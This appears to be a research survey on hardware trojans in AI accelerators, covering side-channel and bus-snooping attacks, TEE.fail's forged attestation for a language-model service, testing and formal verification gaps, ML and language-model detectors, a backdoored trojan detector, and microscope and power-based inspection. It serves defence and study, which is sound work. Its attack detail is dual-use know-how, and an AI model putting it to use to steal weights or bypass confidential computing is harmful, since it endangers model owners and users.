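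Lee and colleagues mention another trojan design, for accelerators that do arithmetic inside memory using analogue signals. It ties the power use of a large block, such as the converter that turns those signals into digital numbers, to the secret weights. The overall evidence on AI accelerators is thin. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a trojan stole a model, user data or a key from a complete, working accelerator.

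### Reading an accelerator's power use

Researchers have learned a lot from accelerators without altering them. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) ran a digit-reading network on a small Xilinx FPGA, using an accelerator built with FINN, and put a sensor on the same chip. The sensor measured how far a signal travelled along a chain of circuits in a fixed time. When the accelerator drew more power, the chip's voltage dipped and the signal slowed.

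The researchers built eight versions of the accelerator, with four degrees of parallelism and either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. They made 800 recordings of each, trained a classifier on most of them and tested it on the remaining 1,280. It identified the settings with 96.7% accuracy from a single recording and 99.96% when it averaged four. Guessing would get the number format right half the time and the degree of parallelism right a quarter of the time. Each attack took less than a second of computing.

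These percentages refer to the accelerator's settings, and the attack recovered none of the network's weights. The attacker also knew the network in advance and had only eight possibilities to choose from. But the conditions were otherwise fairly realistic, since the accelerator was processing unknown pictures and a processor on the same chip added noise. Lomet and colleagues see the attack as a first step, because an attacker generally needs to know these settings to recover weights from power use.

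Recovering the weights is much harder, because hundreds or thousands of multipliers work at the same time and an observer sees only their combined power use. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt that did not fully succeed, even with very simple networks, on a commercial accelerator for small devices. In some cases, users' inputs have leaked through changes in power use during the first layer, which can reveal the outline of a handwritten digit or of a medical image with a plain background.

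The sensor in the FINN experiment was extra circuitry on a shared chip, separate from the victim's design. An attacker using it had to infer what the accelerator was doing from faint changes in voltage, whereas a trojan wired to the weight memory could read the weights directly. The difficulty of side-channel attacks is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to steal the same information with a trojan.

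### Recording traffic on the bus

An attacker can leave the chip alone and record the data sent to it. In the Hermes attack, published in 2021, researchers recorded the unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its GPU. From this traffic they reconstructed complete neural networks with the same accuracy as the originals. PCIe carries gigabytes a second, so bandwidth did not limit the attack.

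The recorded bytes are unlabeled, so the attacker has to work out which are weights. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that common AI software makes this easier because it stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. The pattern of memory addresses can also reveal a network's structure, since each layer reads what the previous one just wrote.

Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs can encrypt this traffic as part of confidential computing, a set of protections meant to keep a customer's data secret even from whoever runs the machine. Hermes therefore shows what leaks from a system without this protection. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an analysis of Nvidia's system, the encryption covers most of the data, but some of the bookkeeping information for messages between the driver and the GPU remains readable.

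In 2025, an attack called *TEE.fail* got around confidential computing by stealing a key from the server's main processor. For the attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, from second-hand parts. It cost less than $1,000 and could be assembled with only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

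Intel and AMD processors encrypt the memory of protected programs, but in these systems the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt it directly but can recognise a value that has appeared before. The researchers built a dictionary of such values and used it to recover an Intel attestation key while the processor signed a single report. On an AMD system, they extracted signing keys from a widely used encryption program.

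Chuang and colleagues could use the Intel key to sign false reports for any machine. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. This let them run a language-model service that passed the checks but had none of the promised protections. A customer would have believed that their questions were secret, though the operator could have read them.

TEE.fail extracted keys rather than model weights, without altering the processor or the GPU. It required more than a few minutes alone with a server. The interposer could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the right data there. An attacker would therefore need to control both the software and the hardware, as a dishonest operator does but a burglar usually doesn't.

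Both manufacturers say that their products are not designed to withstand this. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. The companies expect the data centre to keep intruders away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in its current processors through an update, so the weakness will probably last as long as the processors do.

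## Why ordinary testing misses a trojan, and what better verification can find

Chip makers test whether a design matches its specification and whether each finished chip is free of manufacturing defects, but both tests can miss a trojan.

To find defects, a machine feeds every chip a set of test patterns. Software derives these patterns from the netlist by finding, for each wire, inputs that would produce a wrong output if the wire were stuck at 0 or 1. If a foundry adds gates, they are not in the netlist, so the software creates no patterns to test them. If the trojan was already in the netlist, the software creates patterns for its gates too, but these only check that the gates were manufactured correctly. A pattern might switch the trojan on, but the expected answers come from the same netlist, so the malicious output would count as correct.

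Checking a design against its specification can miss a trojan for a different reason. Engineers write tests for the functions the specification lists, and they have no reason to test for a function that nobody asked for. The chip gives correct answers until something triggers the trojan, so it can pass all of those tests.

### How long random testing would take

Engineers also try random inputs, hoping to run into behaviour they had not thought of. Suppose they test a million inputs a second and the trigger needs one particular combination of *n* bits. Each input then has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of setting it off, so the average wait is 2ⁿ tests:

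32 bits: 2³² ÷ 1,000,000 per second ≈ 4,295 seconds ≈ 72 minutes

64 bits: 2⁶⁴ ÷ 1,000,000 per second ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 585,000 years

A week of testing would have about a one in 30 million chance of meeting the 64-bit condition. With a thousand test machines, the average wait would still be 585 years. Engineers can improve the odds by choosing inputs that target signals that rarely change, but *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) points out that this takes a lot of computing on large designs.

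Better test inputs do not help against a trigger that only counts clock cycles. At the first TPU's 700 MHz, a 32-bit counter runs out after about six seconds, a 48-bit counter after 4.7 days and a 56-bit counter after 3.3 years. Simulators are far slower than chips, and one running at 1,000 cycles a second would need nearly 50 days to get through the 32-bit count.

### No clean copy to compare with

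Formal equivalence checking uses software to prove that two versions of a circuit always behave the same, without trying every input. Chip companies use it to confirm that their design tools have translated a circuit correctly. It should also expose a trojan that someone added to the later version, however rare the trigger.

But the proof shows only that the versions agree, so a trojan that came with a purchased IP core passes the check. To catch it, the customer would need a clean version from another source. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) says one is often unavailable.

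AI accelerators are easier to check in one respect, because an ordinary computer can do the same calculation. If the network uses 8-bit integers and the software follows the chip's rounding rules, the two results should match exactly. The owner can check the chip's answers this way, but not its power use or radio emissions, and still has to choose inputs that would reveal a trojan.

### The gap in FINN's checks

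The FINN compiler already makes this kind of comparison. FINN's *Functional Verification* page describes simulating the design in Python, in C++ and as generated hardware, in most cases one layer at a time. According to *FINN-Tro*, the check resets the design after one input image, so it never reaches the fifth, when the published trojan first acts.

Testers could have caught this trojan with a simple change, by feeding in at least five pictures in a row without a reset and comparing every result. The comparison should include the logits as well as the final answers, because the logits would usually differ as early as the fifth picture. One payload swaps the logits of two classes, which changes the final answer only for pictures in those classes, or about a fifth of them. In a run of 100 pictures, the periodic version acts on 20, and there is about a 1% chance that none of the 20 belongs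 to either class. For the payload that suppresses a single class, the chance of seeing no wrong answer is about 12%.

*FINN-Tro* notes that an attacker could respond by choosing a number larger than five. On the test board, the digit reader could process 2³² pictures in 97 minutes, but the photograph network would need 25 days.

Even a longer test relies on the doctored compiler to carry out the check. An attacker who can change one part of the compiler can probably change the part that does the checking too. Making the comparison on a separate machine, with software from another source, would be safer.

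### Searching for inactive logic

A dormant trojan has no effect on a chip's outputs, and several tools look for such logic. Duque Antón and colleagues describe how attackers' methods have kept up with the tools. Unused Circuit Identification, a technique from 2010, finds circuitry that made no difference during testing. A year later, a team that included two of its inventors built malicious logic that affected the outputs during tests even though its trigger had not been met. Two more tools, VeriTrust and FANCI, followed in 2013. VeriTrust examines states that the tests never reached, and FANCI estimates how likely each wire is to influence an output. By 2014, researchers had shown that trojans with more complex, multi-step triggers could escape both.

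This kind of analysis needs no clean reference, and simple versions run quickly even on large designs, but it raises false alarms. Popryho and colleagues note that legitimate features can look just like a dormant trojan, such as test circuitry and clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of a chip. Nobody seems to have published error rates for these tools on an AI accelerator.

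### Tracking where secrets can go

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to sensitive data, such as a key, and determines where the label can travel. An AND gate, for example, passes on information from one input only when the other input is 1, because a 0 holds the output at 0. If the label can reach an output that should not carry that data, the design has a leak. An analysis that covers all possible inputs can find the leak even if no one knows the trigger.

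Engineers have to write a rule for each path that data must not take. A rule that weights must never reach the radio transmitter should catch the Wi-Fi trojan, which connects the weight memory to it. A rule for the accelerator's normal outputs is much harder to write because every answer depends on the weights. A label on the weights would reach the output even in a clean chip, and a trojan could hide stolen bits there. Duque Antón and colleagues say that the method also does not detect leaks through physical side channels such as power use.

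Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) say in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that formal methods, including this one, require a lot of computation on large industrial circuits. They also warn that engineers may have to search a large region of the circuit by hand after a failed check.

### Proofs that need no reference

Bounded model checking examines everything a circuit could do within a set number of clock cycles, so it misses a trojan whose counter takes longer than that to trigger it. Duque Antón and colleagues avoid this limit, and the need for a trojan-free reference design, by comparing a design with a second copy of itself.

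Their software gives both copies the same input but lets each start in any state, so one copy's trojan may have just been triggered while the other's is still dormant. If the copies can respond differently, the proof fails and the software reports which signals differed. Because a copy can start in the state that any history would leave it in, a trigger that takes years to reach is no harder to find than one that takes a second.

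The researchers tested the method on 28 trojans in encryption circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of sample trojans. The method found all of them, 27 through a failed proof and one through an extra check for signals the proofs had not covered. Each proof took one to three seconds. On trojan-free circuits, the method raised no false alarms for AES and two for RSA, another encryption method, and the researchers resolved both.

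The trojan in *FINN-Tro* should fail the same test. If one copy's counter is at four and the other's is at zero, the two will treat the next picture differently. But nobody seems to have tried the method on an AI accelerator. It works best when each result depends only on the current input, as in an encryption circuit or an image classifier with fixed weights. A chip running a language model also stores information about the conversation so far, and its answers should depend on it, so engineers would have to require that information to match in both copies.

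The method also cannot find a trojan that reacts only to the current input, because both copies then misbehave in the same way. Duque Antón and colleagues leave these trojans to other techniques. HAMLOCK might be such a trojan, since it responds to a mark in the current picture.

Proofs also become much harder as circuits grow. Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, studied a related check of whether identical inputs always produce identical outputs. They ran it on NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from Nvidia with about 16 million gates, but it had not finished after 12 hours. They then split the design into 89 parts, 46 of which suited the check. The faster version of the check found 11 bugs, in an average of 1.2 minutes each. For large industrial designs, the researchers reported one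 person-month of work, compared with nine for conventional testing.

Those bugs were ordinary design errors, and the researchers left security flaws to future work. They also translated NVDLA's hardware code into C by hand before checking it. A trojan in the original code could easily be lost in translation, and the proof would then apply to a circuit without the trojan while the factory built the one with it. Many current chips are also far larger than NVDLA, with up to tens of billions of gates.

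In proof-carrying hardware, the supplier delivers the circuit with a formal proof that the design has properties agreed with the customer. The customer's software checks the proof, which is usually much easier than constructing one. The customer does not have to trust the supplier, but the proof covers only the agreed properties. No one seems to have published results for an AI accelerator.

### Detectors that learn from circuits

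Machine-learning detectors can handle larger designs, but they cannot prove that a design has no trojan. Most treat the netlist as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as links, and look for unusual patterns.

The detector in *ADVERSARIAL* works without a clean reference or examples of trojans. It first rewrites the whole circuit as AND gates and inverters, so that similar logic looks alike. A model then learns which connections are common in that design and ranks the nodes from most to least unusual, and an engineer inspects the top of the list. For five of the 14 circuits, the table shows how many of the trojan's nodes ranked in the top 10%, averaged over five trojans per circuit.

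| Circuit | Nodes | Nodes to inspect | Trojan nodes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| c6288, a multiplier | 2,457 | 246 | 100% |
| s13207, a small circuit with memory | 2,847 | 285 | 12% |
| s15850, a small circuit with memory | 3,557 | 356 | 10% |
| MOR1KX, a processor | 95,759 | 9,576 | 90% |
| PicoRV32 processor with encryption circuits | 9.87 million | 987,000 | 90% |

The average for all 14 circuits was 60%. Inspecting a random tenth of the nodes would find about 10% of the trojan nodes, so the ranking was no help on s15850 at this cut-off. On the largest design, the engineer would find 154 of the 171 trojan nodes, but only about one in 6,400 nodes inspected would be malicious. Recognising a few malicious nodes might be enough to expose the trojan, though 987,000 nodes is far too many to examine by hand.

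Computing time grew in proportion to circuit size, so the detector could probably process a much larger chip. None of the test designs was an AI accelerator. The perfect result on the multiplier is encouraging because accelerators contain thousands of multipliers, but their control logic may be harder to check. The smaller public circuits also lacked the built-in test logic of commercial chips, which can look as unusual as a trojan. Popryho and colleagues suggest filtering it out first.

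Other detectors learn from labelled examples, and their results depend heavily on the circuits used to test them. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* tested three detectors trained on Trust-Hub circuits, which have at most tens of thousands of gates, on seven designs with up to 1.78 million nodes. One detector could not process the four largest designs and, from the second design on, did no better than chance at finding the rarest signals. The most successful detector was 49% to 70% accurate and identified parts of the affected regions, but not the exact trigger.

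These results are a reason to be cautious about very high scores. The 2026 review *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* mentions a detector with an F1 score of 99%, a measure that penalises both missed trojans and false alarms. That detector had to decide whether a whole module contained a trojan, which is easier than finding the responsible gates. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) describes a contest in which detectors had to find the gates without a clean reference. One based on BERT, a language model from 2018, was only moderately successful on circuits the organisers had kept hidden. The paper proposes hand-written rules for recognising trojans instead.

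### Language models as reviewers

A language model can check a circuit's source code for trojans, much as a human reviewer would. In *TrojanWhisper*, Badawy (2024) tested general-purpose models on code with planted trojans. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every trojan in the original code and raised no false alarms. After changes to the code, Gemini still found them all, while GPT-4o found 85.7%. Both models were better at locating the trigger's lines than the payload's. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better.

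In July 2026, a University of Florida team presented VeriChat, a system that combines language models with ordinary verification software (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The team gave it a library of 28,221 papers and articles, along with open-source programs for simulating circuits and proving properties. They asked it to examine a small part of an AES encryption circuit that contained a planted trojan. Three particular bytes in a row triggered the trojan, which then leaked the key through a status light, one bit at a time.

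The code had no syntax errors, but when VeriChat had it converted into gates, the result contained seven flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) that the circuit did not need. VeriChat then wrote a simulation that sent the three bytes, and the key appeared on the status output. It also tried to prove that the light stayed off after those bytes. Its first two attempts used unsuitable properties, which it corrected using the error logs. The proof software then found a counterexample, which confirmed the leak.

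The demonstration was easy. VeriChat could read the exact trigger bytes in the source code, and both the simulation and the final property used them. The trigger was also not very rare, since three bytes have only 2²⁴ possible values. Random input at a million bytes a second would set it off after about 17 seconds on average, although a test that checked only the encrypted data would probably miss the leak. Testing one trojan in a tiny circuit also can't establish an error rate. The paper's headline figure of 87.73% is the share of factual claims that were correct in VeriChat's answers to 40 questions, not the share of trojans it found. In another test, VeriChat rejected 23 of 25 questions built on invented facts.

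Some of the same researchers applied similar methods to NVDLA, an AI accelerator, in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). They used an automated system of language models to examine the block that receives configuration requests. The system wrote a test plan and sent the block 31 requests in simulation. The block forwarded 30 without checking whether the sender had permission, and the other went to an unused address. The researchers were looking for design weaknesses rather than trojans, and the rest of the chip may stop such requests before they reach the block. But the result is evidence that language models can already do useful checks on a real accelerator design. Hasan and colleagues insist that engineers confirm the models' conclusions through simulation or proof.

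### Backdoors in the detector

A company that uses machine learning to look for trojans also has to trust whoever trained the detector. In *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train one. The firm builds in a backdoor, a small second network that reverses the detector's verdict when it recognises a secret mark in a circuit. The mark is a few changes that leave the circuit's function intact.

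Retraining weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. After the customer retrained the detector on other circuits, the mark still worked in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the design of the second network. Adding randomly altered circuits to the training lowered this to between 61% and 76%, but in one case also cut the detector's accuracy on ordinary circuits to 75%.

Replacing the detector with a Bayesian network, whose weights vary randomly, reduced the attack's success rate to below 50%. Neural Cleanse, the scanner that failed against HAMLOCK, identified 89% of the backdoored detectors on average, but took more than four hours on the largest type. A faster scanner, ABS, identified 77%. Both scanners need access to the detector's internal workings, so a customer who receives only its results cannot use them.

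## Inspecting the finished chip: electron microscopes and power measurements

A foundry that alters a layout does so after the designer has finished checking it, so reviewing the design files cannot reveal the change. Inspectors have to examine the chip itself by photographing its circuits or measuring the power it draws.

### Photographing every cell

Designers build most of a layout from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a single logic gate or a one-bit memory. The cells sit in rows, and filler cells, which contain no logic, occupy the gaps. An attacker at the foundry can replace a filler cell with a logic cell, or one logic cell with another.

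The cells lie at the bottom of the chip, beneath the layers of metal wiring, so inspectors can reach them from the back. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) describes grinding away silicon behind the circuits with a milling machine, then etching off the rest with a chemical. A scanning electron microscope, which forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a surface, then takes thousands of pictures. Bright dots in the pictures mark the vias, short vertical connections between the layers.

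Software joins the pictures into one large image and lines it up with the layout. The image is mirrored because it shows the chip from behind, and small joining errors skew it slightly, so the software has to stretch it to fit. It then cuts out each cell. If the layout has filler at that spot, the software looks for vias, which would mean someone has put logic there. If the layout has a logic cell, the software compares the picture with that of another cell of the same type.

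### The search for 40 planted changes

Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips that one of them, Thorben Moos, had designed during his doctorate. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts, which produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout. He made ten changes to each layout. Four were equivalent to adding a logic cell to the chip, and six to replacing one. The rest of the team searched for the changes without knowing what he had altered or where.

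The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, named by size in nanometres. A smaller number generally means smaller, more densely packed cells.

| Process | Cells | Area photographed | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
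| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600. The press release, Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, gives the total as "more than 1.5 million" cells, possibly because it leaves out filler cells. Dirt also interfered, since a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

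The software checks each cell separately, so a trojan is no harder to find with this kind of inspection when the rest of the chip is large. Papers that propose trojans often call them undetectable because they make up such a small share of the chip. On the 28-nanometre chip, the team found all four added cells, each less than a millionth of the total. The HAMLOCK circuit enlarged its accelerators by up to 0.10%, so if a foundry added it, the microscope would probably reveal many extra cells.

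This kind of inspection would miss some of the other trojans. Warnecke and colleagues put their weight-swapping trojan in an FPGA's bitstream, so the silicon was as the manufacturer had designed it. The team in Bochum also photographed only the lowest layer of each chip. Swapping the input wires of an adder, as in the simulated ageing attack, changes the wiring above the cells and might leave that layer unchanged. To find such a change, inspectors would have to remove the wiring layers one at a time and photograph each one.

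The method also assumes that the original layout is clean, as Puschner and colleagues state, so it can't find a trojan that came with a purchased IP core. Buyers who don't have the layout can't use the method.

### Cells that look alike

Better pictures might have revealed the three missed cells, or the cells might simply have looked too much like the ones they replaced. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same pictures to find out. They made a model of each cell type by combining up to 50 examples, which removes most of the dirt and noise, and then compared the positions of the vias:

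similarity = vias that match ÷ all vias in the two cells, counting each matching pair once

For example, two versions of an OR gate had 12 matching vias out of 16, a similarity score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are the same.

The new method flags a cell if it looks more like another type than the one named in the layout. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. It reduced the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but on the 65-nanometre chip false alarms rose from six to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright blemishes in the pictures as vias.

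The 24 replacements were random, but a skilled attacker would choose more carefully. In all four cell libraries, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that look identical or nearly identical but do different things. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with a score of 1. Most of the pairs are logical opposites, such as an XOR gate and an XNOR gate, which gives a 0 wherever the XOR gives a 1.

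The researchers altered layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor core, to find out how much damage such a swap could do. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre one, made the processor treat every program as fully trusted. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but the original pictures already included nearly all the cells they needed.

This trojan has no trigger, so a test in which an ordinary program tries to open protected memory would expose it immediately. Testing would also expose most inverted signals in an accelerator's arithmetic, because the chip would give wrong sums from the first day. A trojan that stays dormant until a rare event would need many more swaps, according to Dorschel and colleagues. Ordinary testing and microscopy can therefore each catch some trojans that the other misses.

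Designers can also avoid the look-alike cells. When the researchers banned the nine cell types in the five matching pairs from their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still use the banned cells, but no cell in the design would resemble them closely enough to be replaced unnoticed.

Look-alike cells may be more common in newer chips. The average similarity between cells was about 0.5 in the 28-nanometre library and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they had only one library at 28 nanometres and none from the much finer processes used for current AI accelerators.

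### Trojans that add no gates

An attacker at the foundry can also change what a cell does without changing its shape. Manufacturers make silicon conduct by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. One type adds electrons, and the other leaves gaps where electrons are missing. A transistor works only if each part has the right type of dopant.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) explained in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how a foundry could swap dopants so that a gate always outputs 1. The swap leaves the wiring and the outlines of the transistors unchanged, so the trojan takes up no extra space.

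Their main example was the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which helps to create encryption keys. Working on the design rather than an actual Intel chip, they fixed most of the generator's stored bits at constant values and left only 32 random. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests, but a computer could quickly try the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities left to anyone who knew the constants. The altered generator could also pass the processor's built-in self-test, which compares only a checksum of the output. An accelerator that makes its own encryption keys could be vulnerable to the same change.

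Becker and colleagues thought that dopant changes would be extremely difficult to detect in pictures of a chip. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could detect them.

The beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. If the spot is connected to a large conducting area, other electrons flow in to replace the lost ones, and the spot looks bright. A spot that receives fewer replacement electrons stays charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks darker. The dopants determine which connections exist, so a dopant of the wrong type changes the brightness. On a test chip, Sugawara and colleagues distinguished all four possible combinations of a dopant and the silicon around it.

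The chip came from a 180-nanometre process, which is very coarse by today's standards. The inspectors also have to photograph an additional layer, and distinguishing all four combinations can take four times the usual magnification. Each picture then covers a sixteenth of the area, so they may need 16 times as many pictures. Dorschel and colleagues still consider this kind of imaging costly and difficult for a whole chip. The equipment is improving, mainly for engineers who investigate faulty chips. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), an October conference talk, presented a machine that strips layers and photographs them without exposing the sample to air between steps.

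### From a few samples to a whole shipment

The largest AI processors measure about 800 square millimetres. The 28-nanometre test took 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres. At that pace, photographing one layer of such a processor would take one microscope about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years. Several microscopes could share the work, and faster ones exist, but current chips have smaller features, so the same area requires more pictures. At that test's false-alarm rate, inspecting a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms.

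Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope also destroys it. X-rays can image a circuit without damaging it, but at this level of detail they have so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon but gives a much coarser picture. In practice, inspectors take apart a few chips and use others from the same batch.

How much they learn about those other chips depends on how the attacker worked. If someone altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same trojan, and one carefully inspected sample could expose it. But if a fraction *p* of the chips are altered and the inspectors examine *n* at random, then:

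chance of including an altered chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of ten has only a 9.6% chance of including an altered one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 chips, which is expensive because the inspection destroys them. Sampling would almost certainly miss a single chip that was edited with an ion beam or swapped during delivery.

### Measuring the chip's power use

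Power measurements leave chips intact, so an inspector can test every one. Even a dormant trojan uses a little electricity, because its gates leak current and its trigger circuit responds to the signals it monitors. The inspector runs the same calculation on a suspect chip and on chips known to be clean, and compares the power they use.

Slight manufacturing differences make some chips use more power than others, which makes malicious logic harder to detect from power measurements. Repeating the measurement on one chip averages out instrument noise but not these differences, so the inspector has to compare groups of chips.

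Suppose the power use of identical chips varies with a standard deviation of 5%. The inspector accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The standard formula for the number of chips in each group is:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation ÷ difference)² ≈ 15.7 × (variation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired chance of success. For two trojans of different sizes, the formula gives:

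0.02% more power: 15.7 × (5 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 980,000 chips per group

3.4% more power: 15.7 × (5 ÷ 3.4)² ≈ 34 chips per group

The first trojan is practically undetectable with this method, but an ordinary laboratory could detect the second. Because the ratio is squared, the required group size depends heavily on the assumed variation. If the variation were 1% instead of 5%, the groups could be 25 times smaller, though detecting the smaller trojan would still require about 39,000 chips in each group.

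Amgain and colleagues relied on this variation when they called their HAMLOCK trojan undetectable, but they did not test the claim. They are probably right about their two larger accelerator designs, as long as the inspector looks only at the chip's total power. The argument is much weaker for the smallest design, where the increase was as high as 3.39%.

Even there, comparing groups would work only if most of the suspect chips had the trojan. To judge a single chip, the inspector might flag any that uses more power than 95% of clean ones. An extra 3.4% in power use is less than one standard deviation, so this test would catch only about 17% of the altered chips.

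### Why small regions are easier to check

A trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip may be large compared with the circuits around it. If a chip is divided into 1,000 regions that use equal power, and the entire trojan is in one of them, a trojan that adds 0.02% to the chip's total power adds 20% to that region's. With the same 5% variation between regions, the altered region would be four standard deviations above normal, so measuring a single chip could be enough to detect the trojan.

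An inspector who checks 1,000 regions also has 1,000 chances of a false alarm. Flagging the top 5% would mark about 50 clean regions on every chip. Setting the limit at three standard deviations above normal would flag an average of about 1.3 clean regions per chip and catch the region with the trojan 84% of the time.

An inspector can also look for a region whose power use differs from the rest of the same chip. Much of the manufacturing variation affects the whole chip, so if one region uses more power than average, its neighbours probably do too. A small extra current is also easier to notice when the inspector runs a calculation that leaves most of the chip idle.

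Real measurements are less tidy than this example. A probe that picks up radio emissions from one spot also receives some from the surrounding circuits, and large processors spread their power over many shared connections. Designers can build in sensors or split the power supply into small sections, an approach found in earlier work cited in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026). Amgain and colleagues object that on-chip sensors are a difficult research problem. They are right that the sensors take effort, but this doesn't show that a trojan is undetectable.

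An inspector also needs some chips that are known to be clean, and an electron microscope can provide evidence that they are. The laboratory first measures the power use of a few chips from a batch, then takes them apart and photographs them under the microscope. If the pictures match the layout, the power measurements from those chips become the reference for the others. The laboratory can then check the chips that a company will actually use without destroying them, although this method can miss tampering that the microscope does not reveal.

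Many researchers now train machine-learning models to recognise trojans in power recordings, mostly on small circuits. For example, Puspa, Enan and colleagues worked with an AES encryption circuit and twelve trojans in *An AI-Enabled Side Channel Power Analysis Based Hardware Trojan Detection Method* (2024). AbdelSalam Baltagi, Yehya Nasser and Amer Baghdadi applied the approach to AI accelerators in *ML-Based Hardware Trojan Detection in AI Accelerators via Power Side-Channel Analysis* (2026).

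A high score from any such detector means little unless it was tested on different chips from those used in training. If all the clean recordings came from one chip and all the altered ones from another, the model might have learned only to tell those two chips apart. Researchers can load the clean and altered designs onto the same FPGA in turn to remove manufacturing variation from the comparison, but an inspector can't do this with a shipment of ASICs.

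## Preventing tampering and limiting its effects

Each protection against tampering works against only some attackers, so a company that builds or buys AI accelerators has to combine several. It may still end up with a tampered chip, but it can run the chip in ways that make a trojan less useful.

### Trusted tools, cores and foundries

A designer who buys an IP core can ask for readable source code and review it. Recording a cryptographic hash of the approved version (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does) lets the designer detect whether someone swaps the file later. The hash doesn't help if the vendor planted a trojan before the review and the reviewers missed it.

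Designers can guard against doctored design software by processing the same source code with programs from two companies and comparing the netlists with equivalence checking. A trojan that only one program added would show up as a difference. This takes a second licence and more engineering time. For FPGAs, it also leaves the last step, generating the bitstream, unchecked, because manufacturers don't publish their bitstream formats and designers usually have to use the manufacturer's own program.

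A trusted foundry vets its staff, restricts access to layouts and keeps track of its masks. This makes tampering harder for outsiders and for a single rogue employee, but the foundry will still manufacture a trojan that is already in the layout it receives. Finding such a foundry is the larger difficulty, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The US Department of Defense started its trusted foundry programme in 2004 with IBM, which sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

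Split manufacturing reduces how much a chip designer has to trust a foundry. One foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a trusted one adds the upper wiring, so the first never sees all the connections. The first foundry can still guess many of them, because design software tends to place connected cells close together. The two foundries' layers also have to align very precisely.

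### Leaving no room in the layout

Designers can make it harder for a foundry employee to add malicious logic by using up the free space, wiring tracks and timing slack that extra gates need. Early proposals filled the empty space with extra circuitry. *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans*, a 2022 paper, describes a version that uses self-test circuits as the filling, so a factory test should fail if someone removes them. According to the paper, some of these schemes require more input connections as the filling grows, and the contact pads for those connections take up a lot of expensive silicon.

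If the defence only moves the gaps around, an attacker can recover the space by moving them together again. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) measured several placement defences on a processor and two accelerators, one for encryption and one for signal processing, and found that all the defences left gaps.

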